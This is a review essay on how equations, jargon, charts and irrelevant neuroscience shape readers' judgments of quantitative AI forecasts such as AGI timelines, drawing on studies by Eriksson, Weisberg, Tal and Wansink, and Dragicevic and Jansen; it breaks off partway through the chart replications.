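# How presentation affects readers' judgments of quantitative AI forecasts

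## What readers see in an AI forecast and how their judgments are tested

Some quantitative AI forecasts give the year by which AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Others give the probability that AI development will end in a particular way, such as with AI systems taking control from humans. Academics, forecasting groups and AI companies produce these forecasts, and officials, investors and newspaper readers try to use them. The forecasts are hard to check because most of the events have not happened yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field has no resolved forecasts from which to measure anyone's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

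Readers have to decide how far to trust a forecast, and they may decide partly from how it looks. A forecast's evidential quality is how strongly the data and reasoning behind it support it. Its perceived rigor is how careful and scientific a reader thinks it is. A presentation effect is a change in a reader's judgment caused by how an author presents a claim, while the evidence for the claim stays the same. For example, an equation could make readers surer of a forecast date without adding any support for it, or plain prose could make a sound forecast seem insubstantial.

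### The forms a forecast takes

The shortest form is a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gives 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most human work. Quite a lot sits behind that year. The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The year also assumes that all this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Someone who takes "2050" to mean an even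 chance of AGI by 2050 has read too much into it, since half of 80% is 40%. (Roughly: the two medians need not come from the same expert.)

The same survey gives three points on a distribution over years, all on the same condition: a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Both forms are timeline forecasts, but only the distribution shows readers that the middle half of the probability covers 26 years.

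Medians from different sources often refer to different events. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria are less demanding than many definitions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028, but he was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Side by side, 2028, 2033 and 2050 look like a 22-year disagreement, but part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events.

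An extrapolation continues a fitted trend beyond the data. The usual example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A simulation runs a computer model many times with uncertain inputs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the runs of their model of AI progress in which AI was already speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Those runs gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later.

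A takeover probability is a stated chance that AI systems will take control from humans, usually by a given date, such as "7% by 2060" (a hypothetical example). A dated scenario is a story about the future that gives dates for its events. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published one in February 2026, written as a memo dated June 2028. In the memo, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% and US unemployment has reached 10.2% by that date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). AI 2027, published in 2025, is also a dated scenario, in which AI systems automate AI research.

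News readers may get much less information. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the website Defense One, uses the words "may arrive as soon as next year" about superintelligent AI. Neither the headline nor the line beneath it gives a probability, and "may" could mean 5% or 60%.

Long forecasts tend to mix the forms. The November post by Lifland and colleagues contains four extrapolations, a simulation, percentages and a set of dates, so a reader convinced by it could hardly say which part was responsible.

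### What may change in the reader

A forecast can affect how rigorous a reader thinks the work is, whether they believe its claim, whether they support government action, and what they do, such as selling shares. Any of these can change without the others. A reader may admire a model but reject its main assumption. Sarma and colleagues point out that two officials who accept the same forecast may still want different policies because they weigh the risks and benefits differently or face different constraints.

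The Citrini memo may have changed readers' behaviour without changing their beliefs. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) reports that the memo's authors stated clearly that it was not a prediction, but still names it as the primary reason for a day of heavy selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful and described the week's dip as perhaps "partly caused" by the memo. Nobody can rerun that week without the memo to check whether it caused the selling. Even if it did, traders who thought the memo was nonsense had a reason to sell if they expected it to frighten others.

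Experimenters mostly measure the first two outcomes, using rating scales, but sometimes they measure neither. Much of the research measures how *satisfying* people find an explanation. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews evidence that this feeling often has little to do with whether the explanation is accurate. For example, people prefer longer explanations. A result about satisfaction probably applies more readily to the perceived rigor of an AI forecast than to belief in its date.

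### The experiments

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign readers to two groups. Both groups read the same evidence, but one also sees an equation, technical phrase, chart or image that adds no support to the claim. If the groups' average judgments differ by more than chance would explain, researchers attribute the difference to the added element. Tal and Wansink ran this kind of experiment in 2014 with a short text about a fictional drug that cut the share of people falling ill from 87% to 47%. One group also saw those two numbers in a bar chart.

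The element must actually be irrelevant, though, which is easy to get wrong. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) objected that a chart can help people understand numbers even if it only repeats them. The text in Tal and Wansink's first experiment spelled its numbers out in words, so readers without the chart had more work to do. Dragicevic and Jansen therefore added a test of understanding, in which they told participants to assume that the findings were accurate and asked them to estimate the drug's effect in a group of 20 people. (47/87 is about 0.54, so of 20 people who would otherwise fall ill, about 11 still would.) If the chart improves those estimates, some of the extra belief in the drug may be justified.

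The basic design can show that a chart raises belief in a claim, but not whether the chart makes readers worse at telling good claims from bad. Testing that requires varying the evidence as well. Weisberg and colleagues did so in 2008 with good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Readers saw each explanation with or without a remark that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

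Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, gave this item to 887 German undergraduates over some fifteen years, one version per student. These are the mean ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | Without brain scans | With brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |
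| Gap between good and bad | 0.87 | 0.21 |

The gap between students' judgments of the good and bad explanations shrank by about three quarters, mostly because the brain scans clearly lowered their judgments of the good one. Judgments of the bad explanation rose only slightly. An experiment that tested only one of the explanations would have missed the change in the gap. This was only one item, however, and the results varied a lot between years, stabilizing only after about 400 students.

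Other studies with the same crossed design found different patterns. In the original 2008 study, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that it raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. In an online study with 430 participants and 18 findings, Väth and colleagues found that it raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise and did not reliably change the gap between good and bad explanations. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, though not by much (0.89 against 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3).

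If an equation raises readers' ratings of every AI forecast equally, they trust all of the forecasts too much but can still pick the better of two, whereas if it closes the gap between their ratings of good and bad forecasts, they lose that ability. Experiments on psychology explanations cannot settle which would happen with a forecast of AGI. In the online study, ratings varied between the 18 findings about as much as between good and bad explanations, so a forecasting experiment that used only one forecast could easily be measuring a quirk of that forecast.

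In a between-subjects design, such as the classroom study, each person sees one version, while in a within-subjects design, such as the online study, each person sees several. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because they compare each person's responses to different versions, but participants may guess the purpose of the experiment, and comparing versions may sharpen their judgment. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment in which people compared good and bad explanations directly. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Most people probably see AI forecasts one at a time, which is closer to a between-subjects design.

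To compare results across different rating scales, researchers use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the average ratings in two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Suppose 100 people rate the rigor of a forecast at 6.0 out of 10 on average, another 100 who see it with an added equation give it 6.5, and the standard deviation in each group is 2. The effect size is (6.5 − 6.0) / 2 = 0.25, which is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the equation would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 57% of the time. Now suppose the same people had rated both versions, and their individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.25. Dividing the same half-point difference by 1.25 gives an effect size of 0.4, so it matters which standard deviation a study used.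 Neither effect size converts into years on a timeline or percentage points of takeover probability.

### Arguments and surface cues

Psychologists usually explain why irrelevant elements sway people by distinguishing two routes to persuasion, which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) proposed in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. On the central route, people think through the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on cues that have no bearing on the merits of the case, such as a speaker's good looks.

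Whether readers weigh an argument or rely on cues depends partly on how much the subject matters to them. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested this with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Strong arguments made more difference to students with a stake in the product, while a celebrity endorser made more difference to students without one. Chaiken (1980) similarly found that involved readers changed their opinions more when they got more arguments, while less involved readers changed theirs more when they liked the communicator. By analogy, an official with a budget to set might work through a forecast's assumptions, while a commuter might notice the date and the graph. Ability also matters. The textbook definition in Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* covers people who are unable to weigh the argument as well as those who are unwilling,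 so an official who cannot follow the equations has only cues to rely on, however much she cares.

One difficulty with this research is defining a strong argument. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by pretesting which ones prompted favourable thoughts, so "strong" meant something close to "convincing". *A Normative And Empirical Approach (2002)* examined whether those arguments were also strong by the standards of good reasoning. An experiment on AI forecasts would need to answer that question about its own arguments, because evidential quality has to mean more than what readers find convincing.

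Relying on a cue can be reasonable. Suppose half of all forecasts are well supported, and 60% of those come with a published model, compared with 20% of the rest. A reader who knows only that a forecast has a model should put the chance that it is well supported at 75%, up from 50%. The crossed experiments deliberately remove this link by pairing the cue with good and bad evidence equally often, so they can make a reasonable habit look like an error. The cue does become uninformative if forecasters learn that models impress people and all start including one. In AI forecasting, it is hard to know whether cues and quality are related at all. No AGI forecasts have resolved, so readers have had little chance to learn which features distinguish the good ones.

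### Effects on the forecaster

A question or a model can also change the forecaster's own judgment, which is separate from its effect on readers. For example, elicitation, the procedure and wording used to obtain a forecast, can affect the answer. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 69-year gap. Any effect of the wording occurred before readers saw the results, so a better chart would not remove it.

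Building a model can help forecasters notice when they are wrong. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. When a METR report then implied a speed-up of that size, the forecasters could tell how surprising it was and looked for the fault in the model. All of them now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Modelling may also raise a forecaster's confidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that their dates had barely moved but that better modelling and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident". Whether that confidence was justified depends on the model and the data, so experiments on readers cannot settle it.

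## Irrelevant equations and technical jargon

### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) found that a meaningless equation can make research look better to some readers. Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that people there sometimes used mathematics to make their papers look impressive. To test whether this worked, Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, offering 50 cents for about five minutes' work. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research reports.

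Each person read two abstracts from real, well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which contained this equation:

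T_PP = T_0 − f·T_0·d_f² − f·T_P·d_f

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects, or anything that the symbols could stand for.

For each person, Eriksson took the rating of the abstract with the equation and subtracted the rating of the other one. Half the participants saw the equation on the food-sharing abstract and half saw it on the job-seeker abstract, so any real difference in quality between the papers roughly cancels out of the average. The equation was worth 4.7 points overall, but its value depended on what people had studied:

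| Field of degree | People | Mean advantage (points) | 95% interval (points) | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 | 0.22 |

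The standardised effects are calculated using the standard deviation of the *difference* between each person's two ratings, which ranged from 16.0 to 23.3 points. Using the standard deviation of single ratings instead, the overall effect would still be small: about 0.32 if people's ratings of the two abstracts were uncorrelated, and about 0.17 if the correlation were 0.7. The effect also depends heavily on the 31 people in the "other" group, who were 16% of the sample but accounted for 46% of the total advantage.

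Eriksson's experiment used only one equation, in a sentence stating that the researchers had developed a mathematical model. An abstract that reports a model seems to describe more work, so some people may have rated it higher for that reason while paying little attention to the equation. A control sentence of the same length about something equally irrelevant, such as an interview study, would have helped separate the effect of the apparent extra work from that of the equation. The degrees were self-reported, and the advertisement gave people a reason to claim one. People who study physics also differ from people who study education in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the experiment can't show that the training made the difference, as Eriksson acknowledges. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication in the fourteen years since.

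The result doesn't apply directly to AI forecasts. Eriksson asked people about the quality of research, which is close to perceived rigor, but didn't ask whether they believed the findings. Also, most equations in AI forecasts are relevant, because they state the model that produced the date. But a reader who can't follow an equation can't tell whether it's relevant, and would presumably give it the same credit either way.

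### Neuroscience that explains nothing

Psychologists have run many more experiments on irrelevant neuroscience than on irrelevant mathematics. Most of them follow a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues. In that study, an irrelevant remark about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the remark than without it. Researchers call the effect on non-experts the "seductive allure" of neuroscience.

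In the original materials the explanations with neuroscience were always longer, so perhaps people just liked length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this by writing short and long versions of everything. They padded the plain explanations with more psychology and trimmed the ones with neuroscience. Their participants were 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers, who rated explanations of four findings on a scale from −3 to 3:

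| | Higher-rated version | Lower-rated version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad explanation | 0.58 (good) | −0.13 (bad) | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 (with) | 0.11 (without) | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 (long) | 0.12 (short) | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently. Each effect was roughly 0.13 standard deviations (the standard deviation of ratings was about 1.8), compared with about 0.4 for the quality of the explanation. People were paying attention to quality, but less than one might hope given that the bad explanations only restated the finding. The effect of neuroscience also varied a lot between the four findings. It was clear for two, weak for another, and slightly negative for the last.

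Weisberg and colleagues also had another 159 people rate explanations that referred to the brain either in simple words or in jargon, and the ratings did not differ. This is evidence against the idea that technical terms are what impress people. It also suggests that saying "the forecast comes from a computer model" might make an AI forecast seem about as rigorous as a paragraph on lognormal priors would, though nobody has run that comparison.

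Väth and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. The average effect of neuroscience was mild but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it varied a lot between experiments. Written neuroscience had a stronger effect than brain images. The effect was also stronger when each person saw material both with and without neuroscience, which is a little surprising because the comparison might help people notice that the neuroscience adds nothing. Eriksson's participants also saw one abstract with an equation and one without, so 4.7 points may overstate the effect on somebody who reads a single forecast.

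The meta-analysis's most useful result for forecasts is that irrelevant neuroscience increased people's satisfaction with an explanation, and their sense of having understood it, more than it affected mock jurors' verdicts or how convincing people found the explanation. If equations work the same way, they would make readers of an AI forecast feel that they had understood something, but would change their beliefs about the date less. The analysts had not planned to look for this pattern, and the experiments on verdicts differ from those on satisfaction in other ways, so it needs a direct test.

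There is also some evidence that people's prior views matter. Weisberg and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Scurich and Shniderman in which people rated neuroscience studies more highly only if the conclusions confirmed what they already believed. That study had no version without neuroscience, so it can't show that the neuroscience affected the ratings. But the possibility is serious for AI forecasts, because their readers often already have strong opinions about AI.

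### Why irrelevant material impresses people

Length explains part of the effect, as the 2015 experiment showed. It probably contributed to Eriksson's result too, because the equation came in an additional sentence. But length can't fully explain the effect of neuroscience, because Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings, while adding irrelevant social psychology did not. AI forecasts range from a headline to a hundred pages with appendices, so even a weak preference for length could affect how readers judge them.

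Another proposal is that people like reductive explanations, which explain something through its smaller parts or more basic processes. Hopkins and colleagues tested this in 2016 by taking explanations of findings from six sciences and adding irrelevant language from the next science down, such as chemistry for a biological finding. People rated the explanations with the added language more highly across the sciences, and the effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to explanations of psychological findings. In *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the same researchers asked 82 people which methods would help scientists answer various questions. They mostly picked methods from the same field or the one just below it, rather than choosing physics for every question.

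The reductive account has not replicated well so far. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2016 experiment, which failed (p = 0.376). It was part of a project in which students tried to replicate published psychology studies (138 of them, according to FORRT's *Eleven years of student replication projects*). I wouldn't read too much into this failure, because the students also found no clear difference between good explanations and bad ones that were only restatements (p = 0.062), and that effect was particularly strong in the original. Their experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a subtler effect.

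The account also doesn't easily explain the effect of Eriksson's equation. It added mathematics but did not explain food sharing through the foragers' physical makeup or any other more basic process. Some AI forecasts are reductive, however. A forecast that derives AGI's arrival from the number of arithmetic operations chips can perform explains a social and scientific event through its physical inputs, and might appeal to people for that reason.

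Eriksson suggested that people who don't understand mathematics may hold it in too much awe, or that people may generally be impressed by what they can't understand, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber called the "guru effect". This would explain why the equation impressed people with degrees in education but not people with degrees in engineering. It fits less well with the finding that simple references to the brain had as much effect as jargon, since anyone can understand a statement that part of the brain is involved. Perhaps people respect the science itself in that case, whether or not they can follow the wording.

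The most charitable explanation is that readers assume authors include only what is relevant. This is a good assumption in ordinary conversation. If a mechanic mentions the fuel pump while explaining why a car won't start, the customer reasonably infers that the fuel pump is relevant. Leong and McKenzie looked for this kind of inference in two experiments in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*. In one, 305 people read bad explanations and judged how confident the speaker was. The average judgment was about 4.2 for the plain explanations and about 4.7 when the speaker added either neuroscience or statistics. So people took the additions as a sign that the speaker knew what she was talking about.

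In the other experiment, all the explanations contained irrelevant neuroscience, and Leong and McKenzie asked 216 people whether one should use or ignore that information when judging an explanation. The two thirds who said to use it rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones, at 0.80 and 0.55 on average. The third who said to ignore it rated good explanations about the same as the first group did, at 0.78, but rated bad ones much lower, at −0.74.

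Since people sorted themselves into these groups, careful readers may simply be more likely both to reject irrelevant information and to spot bad explanations. Still, the effect is hard to explain purely as a failure of attention, because most people used the neuroscience on purpose. If people treat equations the same way, telling them to concentrate harder on an AI forecast won't help much, and they would need a reason to doubt that the equation is relevant.

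These accounts can all be partly true, but they imply different results in a test using an AI forecast. If awe is the main cause, explaining the equation in plain words should shrink its effect. If readers are inferring that the equation is relevant, the explanation should remove the effect when it shows the equation is unrelated to the forecast date, and leave the effect unchanged when the equation supports the date.

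### Whether expertise protects readers

Eriksson's participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated abstracts with the nonsense equation 1.3 points lower on average, but the interval ran from about −6 to 3, so they did not clearly penalise it. One might expect a clear penalty, since a meaningless equation suggests that the researchers are confused or bluffing. Perhaps many of these participants did not notice that it was meaningless, because they skipped over it or assumed that the full paper would explain it.

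The effect was at least as large among people who said they had read more than 100 research reports as among those who said they had read between 10 and 100. This matters for AI forecasts because many of their most influential readers, such as policy staff and journalists, read a lot of research but don't have much mathematical training.

The neuroscience experiments found a similar pattern using a better measure of expertise. In their online study, Väth and colleagues sorted people into six levels, from no high school diploma up to postdocs and professors in neuroscience or related fields. In their fitted model, the boost from irrelevant neuroscience fell to zero a little above the level of a natural science degree and turned negative at the top levels, where experts rated bad explanations lower if they contained neuroscience.

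However, expertise did not reliably widen the gap between people's ratings of good and bad explanations. Even some participants with several years in academia gave two or three points out of three to explanations that only repeated the finding. Results were more encouraging in a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues, where experts gave good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. Expertise therefore seems to protect people fairly well from being impressed by irrelevant material from their own field, but it is less clear whether it helps them recognise a bad argument. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own specialty, though their study did not test this.

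It is unclear who counts as an expert on AI forecasts. A machine learning engineer can follow the equations in a timeline model and would probably notice a meaningless symbol. But whether the model supports its date may depend on how fast companies can build data centres or how much research speeds up when AI does more of it, and the engineer may know no more about these questions than anyone else. A neuroscientist can spot an irrelevant remark about the frontal lobe because they know what a relevant one would look like. There are no resolved cases from which anyone could have learned to make that distinction for AGI forecasts.

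### Mathiness

Few published equations are meaningless, but more of them mean less than the surrounding text implies. The economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for this in 2015. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) quotes him as saying that mathiness leaves "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". In proper mathematical theory, each term in the text corresponds closely to a symbol, so a reader who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion. When the correspondence is loose, the text can state a stronger conclusion than the equations support.

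Lipton and Steinhardt found several kinds of irrelevant mathematics in machine learning papers. Some authors add a theorem that doesn't support their main claim. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, includes a theorem about convex problems, which are easier to analyze, although the paper is mostly about non-convex ones. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but Adam worked well in practice anyway, so its success depended little on the theorem. Other authors make statements that sound like theorems but are too vague to check, or mention a famous theorem that has little to do with their case. Lipton and Steinhardt include their own work among the examples and say that a paper with such a flaw isn't necessarily a bad paper.

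They also object to equations built from words that bundle several meanings together. One of their examples is an equation about "intelligence" and "optimization power", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It can be written as:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of an AI system, O is the optimization power applied to improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that O is proportional to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R is inversely proportional to I, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. The mathematics is correct in both cases. But Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the equation assumes intelligence and optimization power can each be measured as a single number, and nobody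 knows how to do that for a system that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. A reader could easily think that someone had derived an intelligence explosion, when the result depends entirely on the assumption about R.

The equation still has some value because it makes clear that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether improvements get harder faster than the system gets better at finding them, which people can then argue about. R is easier to overlook in words alone. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves call mathematics essential for precision, so they want authors to be clear about which claims are formal and which are intuitive.

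Slippage can also happen with quantities that people do know how to measure. Suppose a forecaster notes that AI systems have a time horizon of one hour and that it doubles every seven months. (Both the forecaster and the starting value are made up.) The time horizon after t months is then:

H(t) = 1 hour × 2^(t/7)

A working month is about 167 hours, which takes 7.4 doublings, or about 52 months. This is an ordinary extrapolation. But if the forecaster then writes that AI will be able to do a month of a researcher's work in 52 months, the forecaster has changed the meaning of H. In the equation, H is the length of test tasks that the system completes half the time. A researcher's month includes deciding what to work on, waiting for results and dealing with colleagues, and many jobs require succeeding more than half the time. The equation doesn't support the forecaster's claim, though the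 claim may still turn out to be true.

We can't infer from Eriksson's experiment how readers respond to this, because an equation with no connection to the text is much cruder. I think slippage would be harder to catch, since the symbols have meanings and a trained reader who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. Critics have accused AI 2027 of mathiness, for instance, and a reader needs to look closely at how its model works to judge whether the accusation is fair.

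### Equations in peer review and citation

Lipton recalls that early in his PhD an experienced postdoc told him that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewers behave, not defending the system. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) used software to count the equations in submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, and compared the counts with reviewers' scores.

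Across 8,586 papers submitted to the 2025 conference, the number of equations had a rank correlation of 0.054 with the "contribution" score. With so many papers, this is very unlikely to be chance, but equation counts account for only roughly 0.3% of the variation in the papers' ranks. The number of tables had a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.093. In 6,387 papers from earlier years, the number of equations had no reliable link with scores for either technical or empirical novelty, although Jung and colleagues write in their summary that tables and equations enhance both novelty and contribution.

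They also capped the count at ten equations per paper because the software made mistakes. Theoretical papers in machine learning can have dozens, so a paper with eighty equations was counted the same as one with ten. If the postdoc's advice was about making a paper look formidable, one would expect to see the effect among papers with that many equations. But most ICLR reviewers have the kind of training that was associated with no effect in Eriksson's experiment, so a weak correlation isn't surprising.

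In biology, by contrast, papers with more equations tend to be cited less. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted how often other researchers had cited 649 papers by 2011. The papers were published in 1998 in three ecology and evolution journals. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The reduction compounds, so under their model a paper with two more equations per page than another of the same length would get about half as many citations. The result held when they excluded papers with no equations.

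The drop in citations came from biologists who don't do theory. Fawcett and Higginson classified a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained the word "model", apart from some common phrases such as "model organism". This method was correct for 84.5% of a random sample of 200. Citations from non-theoretical papers were 35% lower for each extra equation per page. Theoretical papers showed no such drop, and if anything they cited long papers more when those papers had many equations. But theoretical papers made up only 22% of the citing papers, too few to offset the drop.

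These results are compatible with Eriksson's. A reviewer or a paid participant has to read and score the text, while a biologist looking for something to cite can stop reading. The same equation could make a paper look more rigorous to its readers and also reduce their number. That seems quite likely for AI forecasts, because hardly anyone has to read the full model. An official who gives up at the first equation may then get the forecast from a news article, which will give the predicted date without the assumptions behind it.

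However, neither study can show that the equations caused anything. Jung and colleagues say their results are correlational but still advise people whose papers scored low to write concisely "with tables/equations". Papers with more equations may be better because the people who wrote them had worked out their ideas more precisely, in which case adding equations to a weak paper would achieve nothing. Similarly, Fawcett and Higginson write that heavy use of equations reduces citations, but papers full of equations may be about narrower questions that fewer biologists work on. Their controls for journal and length don't rule this out. To find out, someone would need to give different readers different versions of the same paper or forecast, as Eriksson did with abstracts.

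Fawcett and Higginson advise explaining equations more fully in words or moving some of them to an appendix. They found no relationship between equations in an appendix and citations, but their estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for each extra appendix equation per page runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more. They also warn that moving the mathematics can hide assumptions on which a model's predictions depend, and recommend stating those assumptions in the main text. For an AI forecast, I would take that recommendation more seriously than the one about appendices, because stating the assumptions helps readers whether or not equations put them off.

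## Charts and scientific images added to a claim

### Two bars and a chemical formula

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University expected even a simple chart to make a claim more persuasive, because people learn at school to associate graphs with science. Almost anyone can read a chart with two bars, so this effect would suggest that irrelevant material can impress people even when they can follow it. Tal and Wansink published three experiments on this in 2014, which Tal describes in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), an article about courtroom evidence.

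The first experiment, about the cold drug that cut illness from 87% to 47%, had 61 participants from Mechanical Turk, about half of whom saw the chart. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on average, compared with 6.12 for the others. Tal and Wansink also asked whether the drug would reduce illness at all, and 97% of the chart group said yes, compared with 68% of the others. These percentages come from small groups, with ten out of 31 people saying no without the chart and one out of 29 saying no with it. The difference in ratings is also imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% interval from almost zero to about 1.4 points.

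The second experiment controlled for the chart's repetition of the numbers. In it, 56 Cornell students read about a smaller drop, from 83% to 63%, and those without a chart got an extra sentence repeating both numbers. Students who saw a chart still gave the drug higher ratings, at 5.75 against 4.66. Some of them saw a chart with its vertical axis cut off at 50%, which made the drop look bigger, but their ratings were no higher than those of students whose chart started at zero. The chart made more difference to students who agreed more strongly with "I believe in science", which fits the idea that graphs are persuasive because people associate them with science.

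In the third experiment, Tal and Wansink told 57 visitors to a shopping mall about an anti-inflammatory drug, showed some of them a chemical formula, and asked how long a dose would work. According to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014), people who saw the formula expected 5.9 hours of relief and people who didn't expected 3.8, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.05). A formula only lists the atoms in a molecule, so hardly any shopper could have inferred a duration from it. The formula is therefore a clearer example of an irrelevant element than the bar chart.

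Tal also mentions an experiment with 111 people, in which one version of the chart raised effectiveness ratings from 6.18 to 7.18. The effect was larger among people who claimed a stronger scientific background. Eriksson found the reverse with the nonsense equation, which had no effect on people with science degrees. The samples are too small for either pattern to be reliable.

### Wansink's other work

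Many of Wansink's other papers have been retracted or corrected. In September 2018 Cornell announced that a committee had found academic misconduct, including misreported data, problematic statistics and a failure to keep proper records of results, according to KBZK's *Celebrated food researcher to step down after research is questioned* (2018). The medical journal JAMA and two of its sister journals had just retracted six of his papers. Cornell had told JAMA that it could not vouch for them because it did not have the original data, according to the Associated Press (2018), which also counted at least 15 corrections to his work. BuzzFeed News' *Cornell University Food Scientist Brian Wansink Just Had Six More Studies Retracted* counts 13 retractions in total, including those six, and Retraction Watch's *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018* lists two more. Wansink said he was proud of the six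 JAMA papers and confident that other groups would replicate them.

The paper on charts was not among these, and it still stood in March 2018. That month, Tal told Discover (*Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper*, 2018) that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, with Wansink as second author. He also said that another researcher had asked for one of the datasets and reached the same results. This makes a calculation error somewhat less likely, but a second analysis of the same 60 or so people can't show whether their answers were a fluke. Testing that required running the experiments again with new people.

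### Four attempts to repeat the chart result

Dragicevic and Jansen did this four times, with 623 participants in total. They expected the chart to raise belief in the drug, as it had for Tal and Wansink, and mainly wanted to know whether it did so by helping people understand the numbers. So after the original questions, they also tested understanding by asking how many people in the group of 20 would still fall ill.

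They scored each answer by its distance from the truth in log-odds. If p is the answer divided by 20 and q is the true proportion, then:

error = | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) |

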